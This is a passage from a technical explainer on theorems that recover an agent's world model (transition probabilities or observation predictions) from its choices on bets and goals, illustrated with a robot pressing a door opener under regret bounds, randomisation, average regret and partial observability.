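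The theorem gives no guarantee about the robot that breaks down, although its bets would reveal p. Meeting a regret bound is sufficient for having a world model but not necessary. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have learned a world model and still violate the bound, for example because it plans badly.

### Rare transitions

Suppose one press in a thousand at the door drops the robot into a pit, from which it can climb back to the corridor. The recovery procedure rounds small probabilities down to 0, so with a hundred trials it estimates the probability of falling into the pit as 0, even from an optimal robot's choices. The estimate rises above 0 only at 693 trials, which requires goals of depth 1,387.

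A robot that presses a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of falling into the pit at least once, yet the table recovered from a hundred trials omits the pit. Richens and colleagues call this a sparsity bias. They infer that an agent with some regret, or with limited goal depth, need not learn every low-probability transition, which they find intuitive because such an agent would need to model only the more common ones.

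How much the agent may leave out depends on which goals it can handle. Take this one, starting in the corridor:

- ⟨now press; eventually press at the door; next be in the pit⟩, or
- ⟨now walk; eventually press in the corridor; next be in the pit⟩.

The second branch is impossible, because pressing in the corridor does nothing. The best achievable chance is 0.001, and a robot that walks has no chance. The regret bound is a ratio, so a robot with any δ below 1 must press first, and to do so reliably it has to treat the fall as possible. Other goals test the robot's estimate of how likely the fall is. The chances of five and six successes in a row at the door are 0.0024 and 0.0007, so a robot that is optimal on all goals up to depth 13 must place the chance of a fall between these two values.

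The theorem as stated assumes competence on every goal up to depth D, which includes goals like these. Such an agent must encode more about rare transitions than the recovery procedure extracts. An agent that is competent only at the counting bets used in the proof can fail to encode the one-in-a-thousand fall.

### One-way doors and changing probabilities

In a communicating process, the agent can repeat any trial as often as the goal requires. Suppose instead that the room has no exit, so the robot can succeed at the door only once. Suppose also that the opener works nine times in ten and the observer asks about ten presses.

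At k = 0, the robot wins the bet on "at most 0" only if all ten presses fail. It wins the bet on "more than 0" only if nine presses fail and the tenth succeeds, because an earlier success would trap it before it had finished its presses. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but the second is nine times as likely as the first, so an optimal robot bets on it. At k = 1, "more than 1" is impossible, so the robot switches. The procedure returns 1/10 when the true value is 9/10, whereas the theorem would allow an error of at most 0.095. If p is below one half, the robot switches at k = 0 and the procedure returns 0. However many trials the goal contains, the robot's choices show only whether p is above or below one half.

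Other goals can still reveal more. The observer could offer a bet between one success and a run of failures, since the robot can complete either. At p = 0.3, a success is more likely than four failures in a row and less likely than three, so p must be between 0.28 and 0.32. But if failure were final as well, as with a jump across a chasm, no goal could include more than one attempt. The agent would then only need to know how the chance of landing safely compares with the chance of falling and with the chances of other events in its world.

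The assumption that the environment is communicating weakens one motivation for the theorem. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal may have to succeed without practice because failure could kill it. But an environment in which the animal can die is not communicating, since no action leads back from death, so the theorem doesn't apply to the transitions for which the animal most needs a model.

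The stationarity assumption ensures that each transition has a single p to recover. Suppose the opener wears out, working half the time for the first five presses and one time in ten for the next five. Over ten presses, an optimal robot makes the same bets as it would at a door with a steady chance of 0.3, so the procedure returns 0.3, even though no press has that chance of working. A goal with only five presses would reveal the difference, because the robot would switch at 2 or 3 instead of at 1, as it would with a steady chance of 0.3.

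If the chance varies with the time of day, the robot can also choose when to press. Suppose the opener works half the time at night and one time in ten by day. The robot then waits for night if it has bet on successes and for morning if it has bet on failures. The best achievable chances of winning each bet no longer add up to 1, so the step in the proof that relied on that sum fails. For ten presses, the optimal robot again switches at 3.

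To do well in either case, the robot has to know more than before, because it must know how the chance changes, but the procedure reduces that knowledge to one misleading number. An observer can sometimes fix this by redefining the state. If "at the door" becomes "at the door by day" and "at the door by night", each has a fixed probability and the theorem applies again. This doesn't work for an opener that wears out permanently. Including the amount of wear in the state makes the probabilities fixed, but the robot can never return to a state with less wear, so the process is no longer communicating.

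### How natural the goals are

Competence on every goal up to depth D is a strong assumption. The robot's world has six state-action pairs, which form 64 sets. With three choices of timing for each set, there are 192 basic goals and about seven million sequences of three basic goals. Any combination of those sequences counts as a goal of depth 3. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

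The proof uses very few of the goals that the regret bound covers. Richens and colleagues point out that recovering one transition probability requires the bound to hold on only n goals, one for each value of k. With n = 20, the robot's 18 transition probabilities require 360 goals. The proof also handles each transition separately, so an agent that is competent only at the goals about the door must still have an accurate model of the door. Lu and colleagues argue that one should assess agents transition by transition, because a single badly learned transition can raise an agent's worst-case δ to 1 even if the agent never needs that transition for its ordinary tasks.

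However, each of the few goals is enormous. At n = 20, an either-or goal has 2²⁰ alternatives, just over a million, and each is a sequence of 41 steps. No one would give an agent such a goal in ordinary work. A developer could train an agent on many useful tasks, and find it competent at new ones, without learning anything about its competence at these goals. Richens and colleagues reply that other, simpler sets of tasks are probably sufficient, and they use one such set in their own experiments.

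Everyday goals often lack the commitment that the proof needs. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm, and it is meant to weigh the two options against each other. In a communicating process it doesn't need to, because if the repair fails it can still look for an engineer, and with no deadline it finds one with probability 1. The robot has to compare the options only if something prevents it from falling back on the second, such as a production line that must restart within the hour. Even then, an observer learns just one inequality from its decision. If the repair takes ten steps that each work 95% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.60. When the robot chooses it over a 50% chance of finding the engineer in time, the observer can infer that the repair as a whole is more likely to succeed, but not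 how likely each step is to work.

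## Proofs for random choices, average regret and simpler goals

The original theorem covers agents that never randomise, do nearly as well as possible on every goal up to some depth, and can accept goals with an enormous number of alternatives. Few trained agents come close to meeting these requirements. In 2026 several researchers relaxed them, mostly one at a time, and found that an agent's choices still reveal transition probabilities, though sometimes less accurately or only on average. In the results below, the agent still sees the full state.

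### Agents that choose at random

Many trained agents choose actions at random, for example pressing with probability 0.7 and walking with probability 0.3. A single first action doesn't reveal such an agent's bet, but an observer can compare the probabilities of the two opening moves, either by reading them from the policy or by estimating them from asking the same question many times.

The regret bound limits how often the agent can make the worse bet. Suppose that the better bet wins with chance u and the worse one with chance v, and that the agent makes the worse bet with probability w. Its chance of success is then at most (1 − w)u + wv, which falls short of the best chance, u, by the fraction w(1 − v/u). The regret bound therefore requires

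w ≤ δ / (1 − v/u).

Cifuentes derives this limit for the counting bets of the main proof, and Nayebi (2026) states it as a general lemma in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. For ten presses at the faulty door (p = 0.3), the limit gives these values.

| k | Better bet | Its chance | Largest w if δ = 0.1 | Largest w if δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than k | 0.972 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | more than k | 0.851 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
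| 2 | more than k | 0.617 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 3 | at most k | 0.650 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 4 | at most k | 0.850 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

A robot with δ = 0.1 must favour the better bet at every k, so its preference switches at 3, like an optimal robot's. A robot with δ = 0.25 may favour the worse bet at k = 2 and k = 3, so its preference may switch at 2, 3 or 4. If it never randomised, it would have to switch at 3.

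In general, a randomising agent must favour the better bet whenever v/u is below 1 − 2δ, compared with 1 − δ for a deterministic agent. An observer who records only the more likely opening move therefore learns as much from a randomising agent with regret bound δ as from a deterministic one with bound 2δ.

This also shows why δ must be below one half. At δ = 0.5 the condition would require v/u to be negative, so the agent never has to favour either bet. The robot that tosses a coin for its opening move is such an agent.

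Using other kinds of goal would not remove the restriction, which Cifuentes attributes to the proof's use of two-way bets. A robot could toss a coin before each goal. On heads it acts optimally for a door opener that works one time in ten, and on tails for one that works nine times in ten. Whichever of the two openers the door has, the robot acts optimally half the time, so it satisfies δ = 0.5 on every goal of every depth. Nobody could tell from the robot's policy which opener the door has.

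For δ below one half, Cifuentes proves that the observer can estimate p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

and the logarithm is the natural one. As in the original proof, the switching point can't lie far out in either tail of the binomial distribution. Cifuentes turns this into a distance with Bernstein's inequality, where Richens and colleagues used Chebyshev's. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality would also work, and it gives √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − 2δ))), which is the original bound with δ doubled. With a hundred trials and p = 0.5, the bounds compare as follows.

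| δ | Deterministic agent | Randomising agent, Cifuentes's bound | Randomising agent, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.071 |
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.117 | 0.112 |
| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.176 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | none | none |

At δ = 0.1, most of the difference between 0.053 and 0.079 comes from the choice of inequality rather than the randomness. When δ is closer to one half, Cifuentes's bound is much better, because L grows slowly. Even at δ = 0.49, the bound falls to 0.014 with ten thousand trials.

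Cifuentes compares the result with tests for prime numbers. A well-known randomised test relies on fairly elementary facts about arithmetic, while the fast deterministic test needs deeper mathematics. Agents that randomise may likewise need only a rougher grasp of their environment, but they still need one when δ is below 0.5.

### Agents that fail on some goals

A regret bound on every goal is a fragile assumption. Richens and colleagues expect that a realistic agent could be highly competent on some deep goals and fail completely on others, which would raise its δ to 1.

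Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, allow a deterministic agent to exceed its regret bound on any given goal with some probability, here called λ. They measure regret as a difference rather than a ratio, so the bound allows the agent's chance of success to be at most ζ below the best achievable.

Because some answers may now be wrong, the observer asks about every k and looks for the single switching point that agrees with the most answers. The estimate's error exceeds

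½√( (1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ)) ) + ε

with a probability of at most ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(λ(1 − λ)) and λ is below one half. With a thousand trials, ζ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the square-root term is about 0.017. Taking ε = 0.01, the error exceeds 0.027 with a probability of about 1.5 per cent, or 3 per cent if overestimates and underestimates count separately, as the proof seems to require. At λ = 0.4 the same confidence needs an ε of about 0.4, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

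The proof also assumes that the agent's failures on different goals are independent, which is a strong assumption. The robot that takes the opener's success rate to be 45 per cent instead of 30, for example, makes the wrong bet at every k from 31 to 44 in a hundred presses. With λ = 0.1, fourteen independent failures would have a chance of one in a hundred trillion. So the theorem covers an agent that estimates the success rate correctly and occasionally makes a wrong bet, but not one whose errors come from a wrong estimate.

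The resulting partial model covers only the actions that the agent's situation affords, meaning those likely to achieve what the agent intends by them. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block with nothing on top of it, but not one across the room. The actions may be whole manoeuvres, such as moving a red block from one place to another, rather than single motor commands.

Khetarpal and colleagues addressed a different claim in their experiments, that partial models reduce the computation needed for planning. A language model proposed feasible moves for a simulated robot arm and predicted their results. With three blocks, a search restricted to those moves needed 2.75 simulations on average to find a rewarded state. A search over all moves found none within its limit of four simulations. The averages come from only four runs, and the experiment did not test whether anyone can recover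 transition probabilities from an agent's choices.

Nayebi does not assume independence. The agent may randomise and may fail completely on some goals, provided its average regret is low. The average covers every transition (s, a, s') and every k from 0 to n, all weighted equally.

This calls for a different estimator. The original procedure stops at the first k where the agent bets on "at most k", so a single wrong answer at k = 0 would give an estimate of 0. Nayebi instead adds up, over all k, the probability that the agent bets on "more than k". For an optimal agent the total is the switching point, because the agent makes that bet at every k below the switch and at none above it. The estimate is

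p̂ = (total − ½)/n,

cut off at 0 and 1. One failed goal can shift this by no more than 1/n.

Regret says little about the agent's choices on close bets, since making the worse one costs almost nothing. Nayebi therefore picks a margin γ between 0 and one half and treats a bet as close if the better side's chance is less than ½ + γ. On every other bet, choosing the worse side loses at least the fraction c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) of the best chance, so the agent can choose it with probability at most δ/c. The close bets all lie within t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) standard deviations of the mean, and the proof allows the agent to get every one of them wrong. Averaged over all transitions, the error is at most

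t/√n + (average regret)/c + a constant divided by n.

For γ = 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.73. If the average regret is 0.05, the middle term is 0.075 at every goal depth. But the observer can choose γ freely, and a larger margin gives a tighter bound when goals are very long. The table leaves out the last term, which is tiny at these lengths.

| γ | c | t | Middle term | Bound at n = 10,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
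|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.150 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 4.36 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| 0.49 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 0.051 | 0.150 | 0.060 |

As γ approaches one half, the middle term falls towards the average regret itself, 0.05. No proof could remove the term entirely, because an agent can have low average regret and still be wholly wrong about a few transitions. Suppose the door robot believes that walking out of the room leads to the door, when it really leads to the corridor, but is right about everything else. Two of its 18 transition probabilities are then off by 1, so its average error is 0.11. It loses nearly every bet about those two transitions and none of the others, so its average regret is also about 0.11. Longer goals don't help, because the robot chooses exactly as it would if its belief were true.

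An average regret is informative only if it is well below 1 divided by the number of states. In an environment with 20 states, for example, an agent that knows nothing about the environment can achieve an average regret below 0.05. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 outcomes add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. Suppose the agent always bets on "at most k". On a transition of probability p, its regret averaged over k is less than p, because it loses mainly at values of k below np. Its average regret over the whole table is therefore below 0.05. Nayebi's estimator turns the agent's choices into a table of zeros, whose average error is 0.05, below the theorem's bound of 0.075.

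The observer can avoid most of this problem by measuring regret separately for each transition. Nayebi's proof bounds the error for one transition at a time before averaging, so the agent's average regret on bets about the door limits the error about the door. An agent that always bets on "at most k" has high regret on those bets, because the opener works quite often. The problem remains for rare transitions.

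The estimator also treats careless errors as uncertainty. Suppose a robot knows the whole table but makes the wrong bet one time in twenty. For an outcome that never happens, the total is about 0.05n, and the estimate is close to 0.05. An observer who recorded only the bet the robot makes more often at each k would get exactly 0.

### Goals with two alternatives

Low regret on counting bets is something an experimenter could measure, since the better side always has at least an even chance. The trouble with them is their length. Cifuentes instead uses either-or goals with only two alternatives:

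- take a now, and then succeed r times in a row; or
- take b now, and then fail n times in a row.

The best chance of completing a run of r successes is pʳ, and the best chance of completing a run of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same argument as in the main proof. An optimal agent's first action shows which is larger. The observer keeps n fixed and raises r until the agent switches to the run of failures.

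At the faulty door, ten failures in a row have a chance of 0.028. One success has a chance of 0.3 and two in a row 0.09, so the robot bets on successes for r = 1 and r = 2. Three in a row have a chance of 0.027, so it switches to betting on the failures at r = 3. The observer knows that p² is at least (1 − p)¹⁰ and that p³ is at most (1 − p)¹⁰, which puts p between about 0.245 and 0.302. Ten trials of the counting bet would leave a wider range, from 0.259 to 0.355.

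If p is above one half, successes and failures swap roles. The observer can find out whether p is above one half by asking the agent to choose between one success and one failure.

In general, a switch at r means that the ratio log(1 − p)/log p lies between (r − 1)/n and r/n. Cifuentes converts this into a range for p and shows that the error is of order (log n)/n. For moderate p, the range is narrower than that suggests. With a hundred trials, the door's p lies between about 0.297 and 0.302.

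The logarithm comes from rare outcomes. If the agent prefers n failures even to a single success, the procedure records p as 0. With a hundred trials, this happens whenever p is below about 0.033, whereas the counting bets round p down to 0 only when it is below about 0.007. The counting bets already guarantee an error of at most 1/n for an optimal agent, so the gain in accuracy is for agents with some regret.

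Regret matters less here because each extra success sharply reduces the run's chance. At the door, adding one success cuts that chance to 30 per cent of what it was. A deterministic robot with δ = 0.4 may choose the worse branch only if that branch has at least 60 per cent of the better one's chance, which can be true for at most one value of r, however large n is. Regret therefore moves the switch by at most one success either way, and its effect on the estimate shrinks as 1/n. In the counting bets, the chances change so gradually near the middle that the number of values of k at which the robot may choose either branch grows as √n.

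Cifuentes proves the (log n)/n rate for deterministic agents with δ below one half, using goals of depth up to 6n + 1. He expects the method to work for larger δ too, and says he imposed the limit only to simplify the proof. The method could probably be extended to agents that randomise, at least for δ below one half, because the rule that such an agent must favour the better bet when v/u is below 1 − 2δ doesn't require the two chances to add up to 1.

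The assumption about the agent's competence also covers far fewer goals. The door robot has about seven million sequences of three basic goals. If a goal may combine any number of these sequences, the number of possible goals has more than two million digits, compared with about 25 trillion possible goals if it may combine only two.

Even the best agent almost never achieves these goals. At the door, the best chance of success near the switch is 0.028 for n = 10 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for n = 100. An experimenter who ran a perfect robot on the longer goal once a second would wait about a hundred million years, on average, for one success. Nobody could run the agent enough times to establish that its chance of success is within 10 per cent of the best achievable, or even at least half of it. Training on success alone wouldn't work either, because the agent would never see a success.

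If regret is the difference between the best possible chance of success and the agent's chance, as in Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem, every agent satisfies a bound of ζ = 0.1 on such goals, because the best chance is far below 0.1. The bound is demanding only if regret is defined as a ratio of the two chances, and for these goals only someone who already knows p can calculate that ratio.

In their experiments, Richens and colleagues used Algorithm 2, a simplified version of the main recovery procedure with simpler goals, and the average error they measured shrank roughly as 1/√n. Algorithm 2 and Cifuentes's theorem both show that a model can be recovered without the original counting bets. Cifuentes also proves a rate for the error on every transition, but the more informative the goals used in that theorem are, the harder it is to check that the agent is competent at them.

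### A single reward function

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent one reward function to maximise rather than a long list of logical goals. An optimal policy for one reward function contains far less information than a full model, only 3 bits in the door robot's case.

The proof in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* assumes an observer who initially considers every possible table of transition probabilities equally likely. The robot has eight deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Exchanging the effects of walking and pressing at the door turns any environment where the best policy presses there into one where the best policy walks there and acts the same elsewhere. This exchange pairs equally likely environments, so the two policies are best equally often. Similar exchanges in the other states show that each of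 the eight policies is best in an eighth of all environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out seven eighths of the possibilities, which is 3 bits of information.

The same figure holds for any reward function that depends only on the state and isn't constant, and for discounted, finite-horizon and long-run average rewards. It also holds for an agent that maximises only the reward at the next step, provided it might start in any state. Planning further ahead changes what the policy reveals about the environment but not how many bits it reveals. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, greater depth requires the agent to have a more accurate model.

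A policy for a second reward function can add at most another 3 bits, and fewer if it overlaps with the first. The result covers only exactly optimal policies that are deterministic and have no memory, and the paper leaves open how much information a nearly optimal policy contains.

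## Proofs for environments the agent sees only in part

In many environments the agent can't see everything that matters. A robot's camera may not show where the robot is, or two situations may look the same to the robot. Researchers call such an environment a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent receives an observation instead of the state. The probability of each observation depends on the state, and the agent has to choose its actions based on its history of observations and actions.

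Richens and colleagues proved their theorem only for agents that see the full state. They left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. In 2026 Cifuentes and Nayebi each answered this question for different kinds of goal.

### Why hidden states break the argument

Suppose the door opener runs on a battery. Each time the robot arrives at the door, the battery is charged with probability 0.25 and flat otherwise. A press gets the robot into the room nine times in ten if the battery is charged and one time in ten if it is flat. There are now two possible states at the door, but the robot sees the same thing in both.

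From the robot's point of view, a press works with probability

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

If the agent's goals mention only what it can see, the chance of winning each side of a bet is an average over the hidden states that fit its observations. Its bets therefore reveal this average rather than the probability in any one hidden state, such as 0.9 or 0.1. Nayebi gives this as the reason the original argument fails.

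Longer goals don't help, because every press takes the robot away from the door and the battery's condition varies at random from one visit to the next. Suppose the opener instead had no battery and a three-in-ten chance of working on each press. That world would have different states and transition probabilities, but it would produce the same observations with the same probabilities whatever the robot did.

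The original proof also relies on a policy that keeps returning to the tested state and taking the tested action. The robot can't follow that policy for "at the door with a charged battery", because it can never detect when it is in that state.

### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes keeps goals that refer to the true states, even though the agent sees only observations. The robot can meet one such goal in two ways. It can start with a press and get into the room on at most k of its first ten presses made with a charged battery, or start with a walk and get in on more than k of them. The robot can't tell which presses were made with a charged battery. Cifuentes proves that the robot's opening moves still reveal the transition probability, with the same error bound as for agents that see the full state and randomise, and again only for δ below one half.

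The proof has to show that the best chance of winning each bet is still binomial. It uses a policy that makes the required opening move and then picks every action with equal probability. The chance that this policy produces a particular sequence of states and actions is the sum of the chances of that sequence occurring with each possible series of observations. Because the policy ignores its observations, and the probabilities of the possible observations in each state add up to 1, the observations drop out of the calculation.

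This leaves the random walker in a fully visible environment, which repeatedly takes action a in state s, reaching s' with probability p each time. As in the original proof, any particular order of r successes and n − r failures has probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Even an agent that sees everything can't do better, so moving at random is optimal, and the rest of the argument holds unchanged.

For ten presses with a charged battery, the chance of at most eight successes is 0.26 and the chance of at most nine is 0.65, so an optimal robot switches bets at k = 9. With a flat battery, it switches at k = 1. From these switch points, an observer recovers the success probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, although the robot has never been able to tell the two conditions apart.

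An agent without memory may need to act at random to reach a state. Cifuentes describes an environment where two states look the same, but the agent must take a different action in each to reach a third. If a memoryless agent never randomises, it takes the same action in both and never reaches the third state, whereas one that acts at random eventually does. An agent with memory doesn't need to randomise, because it can repeat a fixed sequence of actions that has some probability of reaching the tested state from anywhere. For the door robot, repeating "walk, press" forever is enough. Deterministic agents can therefore be optimal on these goals too, and the tighter bound of the original theorem applies to them.

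Cifuentes finds the result somewhat counterintuitive, because it holds even if every state gives the same observation. He offers three comments on it:

- The goals demand very little of the agent, since only the opening move takes any knowledge.
- The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If goals referred only to observations, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an observer could recover in that case.
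- Moving at random is optimal only because the goals set no time limit. Cifuentes warns that with a penalty for slowness the result might be false.

A successful press leaves the door robot in the room, two walks from the door, while a failure leaves it in the corridor, one walk away. A time penalty would therefore favour bets on failure, and the robot's choices would no longer depend on p alone.

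The second comment also limits what the theorem implies about learning. The robot would observe the same things with an opener that always worked three times in ten, so it can't learn the figure of 0.9 from its observations. It would need another source, such as a trainer who tests the battery and scores its attempts. The theorem proves that an agent satisfying the regret bound has the information, but not that an agent could acquire it by exploring.

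### What the agent's regret is measured against

On Cifuentes's bets, an agent that sees nothing can do as well as one that sees everything. On most goals it can't, and then it matters what "best achievable" means. Suppose the robot is at the door and has to bet on whether its next press will succeed. If it could see the battery, it would bet on success when the battery was charged and on failure when it was flat, and would win 90 per cent of the time. Because it can't see the battery, its best strategy is to always bet on failure, which wins 70 per cent of the time.

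*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) shows when such a loss is unavoidable. There is no loss if some single action is best in every hidden state that fits the agent's history. If two groups of hidden states have different best actions, the loss is at least the probability of a group times the value lost by acting wrongly in it, for whichever group makes this product smaller. For the robot the two products are 0.25 × 0.8 and 0.75 × 0.8, so the loss is at least 0.2, which equals the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. If the opener worked three times in ten with a charged battery, failure would be the better bet whether or not the battery was charged, and the robot would lose nothing by not seeing the battery.

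A regret bound that compared the robot with one that could see the battery would therefore penalise it for lacking information it couldn't have. Nayebi avoids this by comparing the agent's choice with the best possible choice given the same history.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

Nayebi's theorems concern what an agent must be able to predict about its own observations. They build on predictive-state representations (PSRs), which Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2001. A PSR describes a system's state entirely by the chances of passing certain tests, each a sequence of actions and observations. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that anyone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows everything about the system's state.

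In Nayebi's version, a test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a pass. For example, "press, and see the room" is a test. After any history that ends at the battery-powered door, the chance of passing this test is 0.3. The test's margin is the distance between this chance and one half, here 0.2.

The agent bets on each test through a report bit, a signal that has no effect on the environment. It reports whether it expects a pass or a fail, the environment then runs the test's actions, and the agent wins if its report was right. The report bit replaces the opening move in the original proof. Since the bet begins wherever the agent is, the agent never has to return to a particular state, and the environment need not be communicating.

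An experimenter chooses how often each history and each test comes up. Nayebi again assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average across these histories and tests, weighted by those frequencies.

### What low regret on tests requires

The first of these theorems limits how often the agent can be wrong when the answer is clear. Call a test clear if its margin is at least γ, and as before let c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Among clear tests, the average probability that the agent makes the worse bet is at most

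(average regret) / (c × the fraction of tests that are clear).

With γ at 0.25, an average regret of 0.05 and half of the tests clear, the agent makes the worse bet on at most 15 per cent of the clear tests. Nayebi concludes that the agent must have some internal means of predicting the outcomes. This follows only if the clear tests include enough likely passes and enough likely fails. An agent that always reported "pass" would have low regret on tests that nearly always passed.

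The agent's bets show which outcome is more likely but not, in general, by how much. Nayebi proves this with an example equivalent to a coin flipped once, out of sight, before the agent starts. The agent's first observation is uninformative. After that, it sees 0 forever if the coin landed heads, which has probability r > 1/2, and 1 forever otherwise. Its actions have no effect. Every test therefore has probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1, and the best bet on each is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.99. The original proof avoided this problem by using bets on counts over many trials, which can't help here because the coin is flipped only once.

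To recover the probabilities themselves, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting that the test will pass and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, λ. The observer repeats the question with K evenly spaced values of λ. With K = 10, these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. At the battery-powered door, an optimal robot bets on "press, and see the room" against the tickets at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and takes the other seven tickets. The observer estimates the probability of passing as the fraction of questions on which the robot bets on the test, here 3/10. For an agent that randomises, the observer averages the probabilities with which it makes that bet.

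Nayebi proves that the squared error of this estimate, averaged over histories and tests, is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

The square root of this bound gives a typical size for the error.

| Thresholds K | Average regret 0 | Average regret 0.005 | Average regret 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.592 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.316 |

This guarantee weakens much faster as regret grows than the one for counting bets, where an average regret of 0.05 allowed an average error of about 0.06 on very long goals. If the agent's belief about a test's chance is off by e, it makes the worse choice only for tickets whose value lies between its belief and the truth. The two options are then nearly equal, so the agent loses little, about e²/2 on average. In a long counting bet, the same mistaken belief leads the agent to back outcomes that almost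 never happen.

### Recovering the dynamics

The lottery method recovers one prediction at a time. If the environment has a linear predictive state representation (PSR), a further theorem recovers a compact rule for computing every prediction. In a linear PSR, the chance of passing any test is a weighted sum of the chances of passing a fixed, finite list of core tests. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) notes that the list never needs to be longer than the number of hidden states. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that some systems have a finite PSR but no model with finitely many hidden states.

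The battery world has four hidden states, but three core tests are enough for a robot that starts in the corridor: "walk, and see the door", "press, and see the room" and "walk, and see the corridor". The battery adds a hidden state but no core test, because its condition doesn't affect anything the robot can predict.

The rule contains a matrix for each pair of an action and an observation. Each matrix converts the present chances of passing the core tests into the chances of seeing that observation after that action and then passing each core test. To recover the matrices, the observer asks lottery questions about all these chances after as many histories as there are core tests. The histories must differ enough in their predictions for the resulting equations to have a unique solution.

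Nayebi's guarantee for the matrices has demanding conditions. The battery world has two actions and three observations, so the observer must estimate 63 probabilities. With the core tests above and histories ending in the corridor, at the door and in the room, the theorem requires at least 38 lottery values for each probability, even if the robot is optimal. The average regret must also be below one in ten thousand, however many values the observer uses. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work for less capable agents. Nayebi expects the method to suit restricted settings that an operator can reset.

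Goyal and Yadav also use resets in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Resets let them recreate a history and query the agent about it repeatedly, and they conclude that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations evolve. Returning the agent only approximately to the intended belief about the state greatly reduces the number of samples needed and adds a small, bounded error. In Nayebi's coin example, if each reset tossed the coin again, the agent could bet on the number of heads in a hundred episodes, and its bets would reveal r.

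### Histories that look alike

Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose now that the battery stays either charged or flat throughout an attempt, and a lamp in the corridor shows green if it is charged and red if it is flat. The robot can no longer see the lamp at the door. The histories "green lamp, walk, door" and "red lamp, walk, door" end with the same observation, but "press, and see the room" has a chance of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second.

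A robot whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after each, so it loses after one colour whatever it gains after the other.

| Chance that the robot bets on a pass | Regret after green | Regret after red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.444 |

Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem generalises this calculation. It concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation. A test separates such a pair if it is likely to pass after one history and likely to fail after the other, in both cases with a margin of at least γ. Let q be the probability that the experimenter chooses a pair that the agent's memory merges and a test that separates it. The agent's regret, averaged over both histories of each pair, is then at least qc/2. For the lamp γ is 0.4, so c/2 is 0.444, and the robot's regret equals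 the bound. If only one test in five concerned the door and the others separated nothing, q would be 0.2 and the bound would be 0.089. A robot with average regret below 0.089 would then have to remember the lamp's colour.

The loss resembles the one Meng and colleagues calculate, but here the robot had the information and failed to keep it, so the loss counts as regret.

The theorem requires memory only where it changes a bet. If the opener worked 90 per cent of the time after a green lamp and 60 per cent after a red one, the robot could forget the colour and bet on a pass every time. It would need to remember the colour to bet well on a longer test that required two successes in two presses, because the chance of passing is 0.81 after green and 0.36 after red. An experimenter who never includes such a test can't conclude that the robot remembers the lamp's colour.

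The theorem doesn't require the memory to be compact or to contain predictions either. A robot that kept a complete recording of its observations would never merge two histories. Nayebi also proves that two agents whose regret vanishes on the same tests must have equivalent memories, up to a relabelling. This result holds only if neither memory keeps any distinction that the clear bets don't need, a condition the complete recording fails.

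### Two kinds of knowledge

The results of Cifuentes and Nayebi concern different goals, so they don't conflict, even though one recovers hidden transition probabilities and the other assumes that this is generally impossible. The original battery world, without the lamp, shows the difference.

| | Cifuentes | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Goals refer to | true states, including hidden ones | observations |
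| Regret | bounded by δ < 0.5 on every goal | low on average |
| What an observer recovers | transition probabilities between true states | chances of future observations, given a history and a sequence of actions |
| Result for a press at the door | 0.9 if charged, 0.1 if flat | 0.3 |

A robot that believed in an opener without a battery would make all of Nayebi's bets correctly but lose many of Cifuentes's. The predictions don't determine the hidden transition probabilities. Deriving the predictions from those probabilities also requires knowing what the agent sees in each state, which Cifuentes's theorem doesn't recover.

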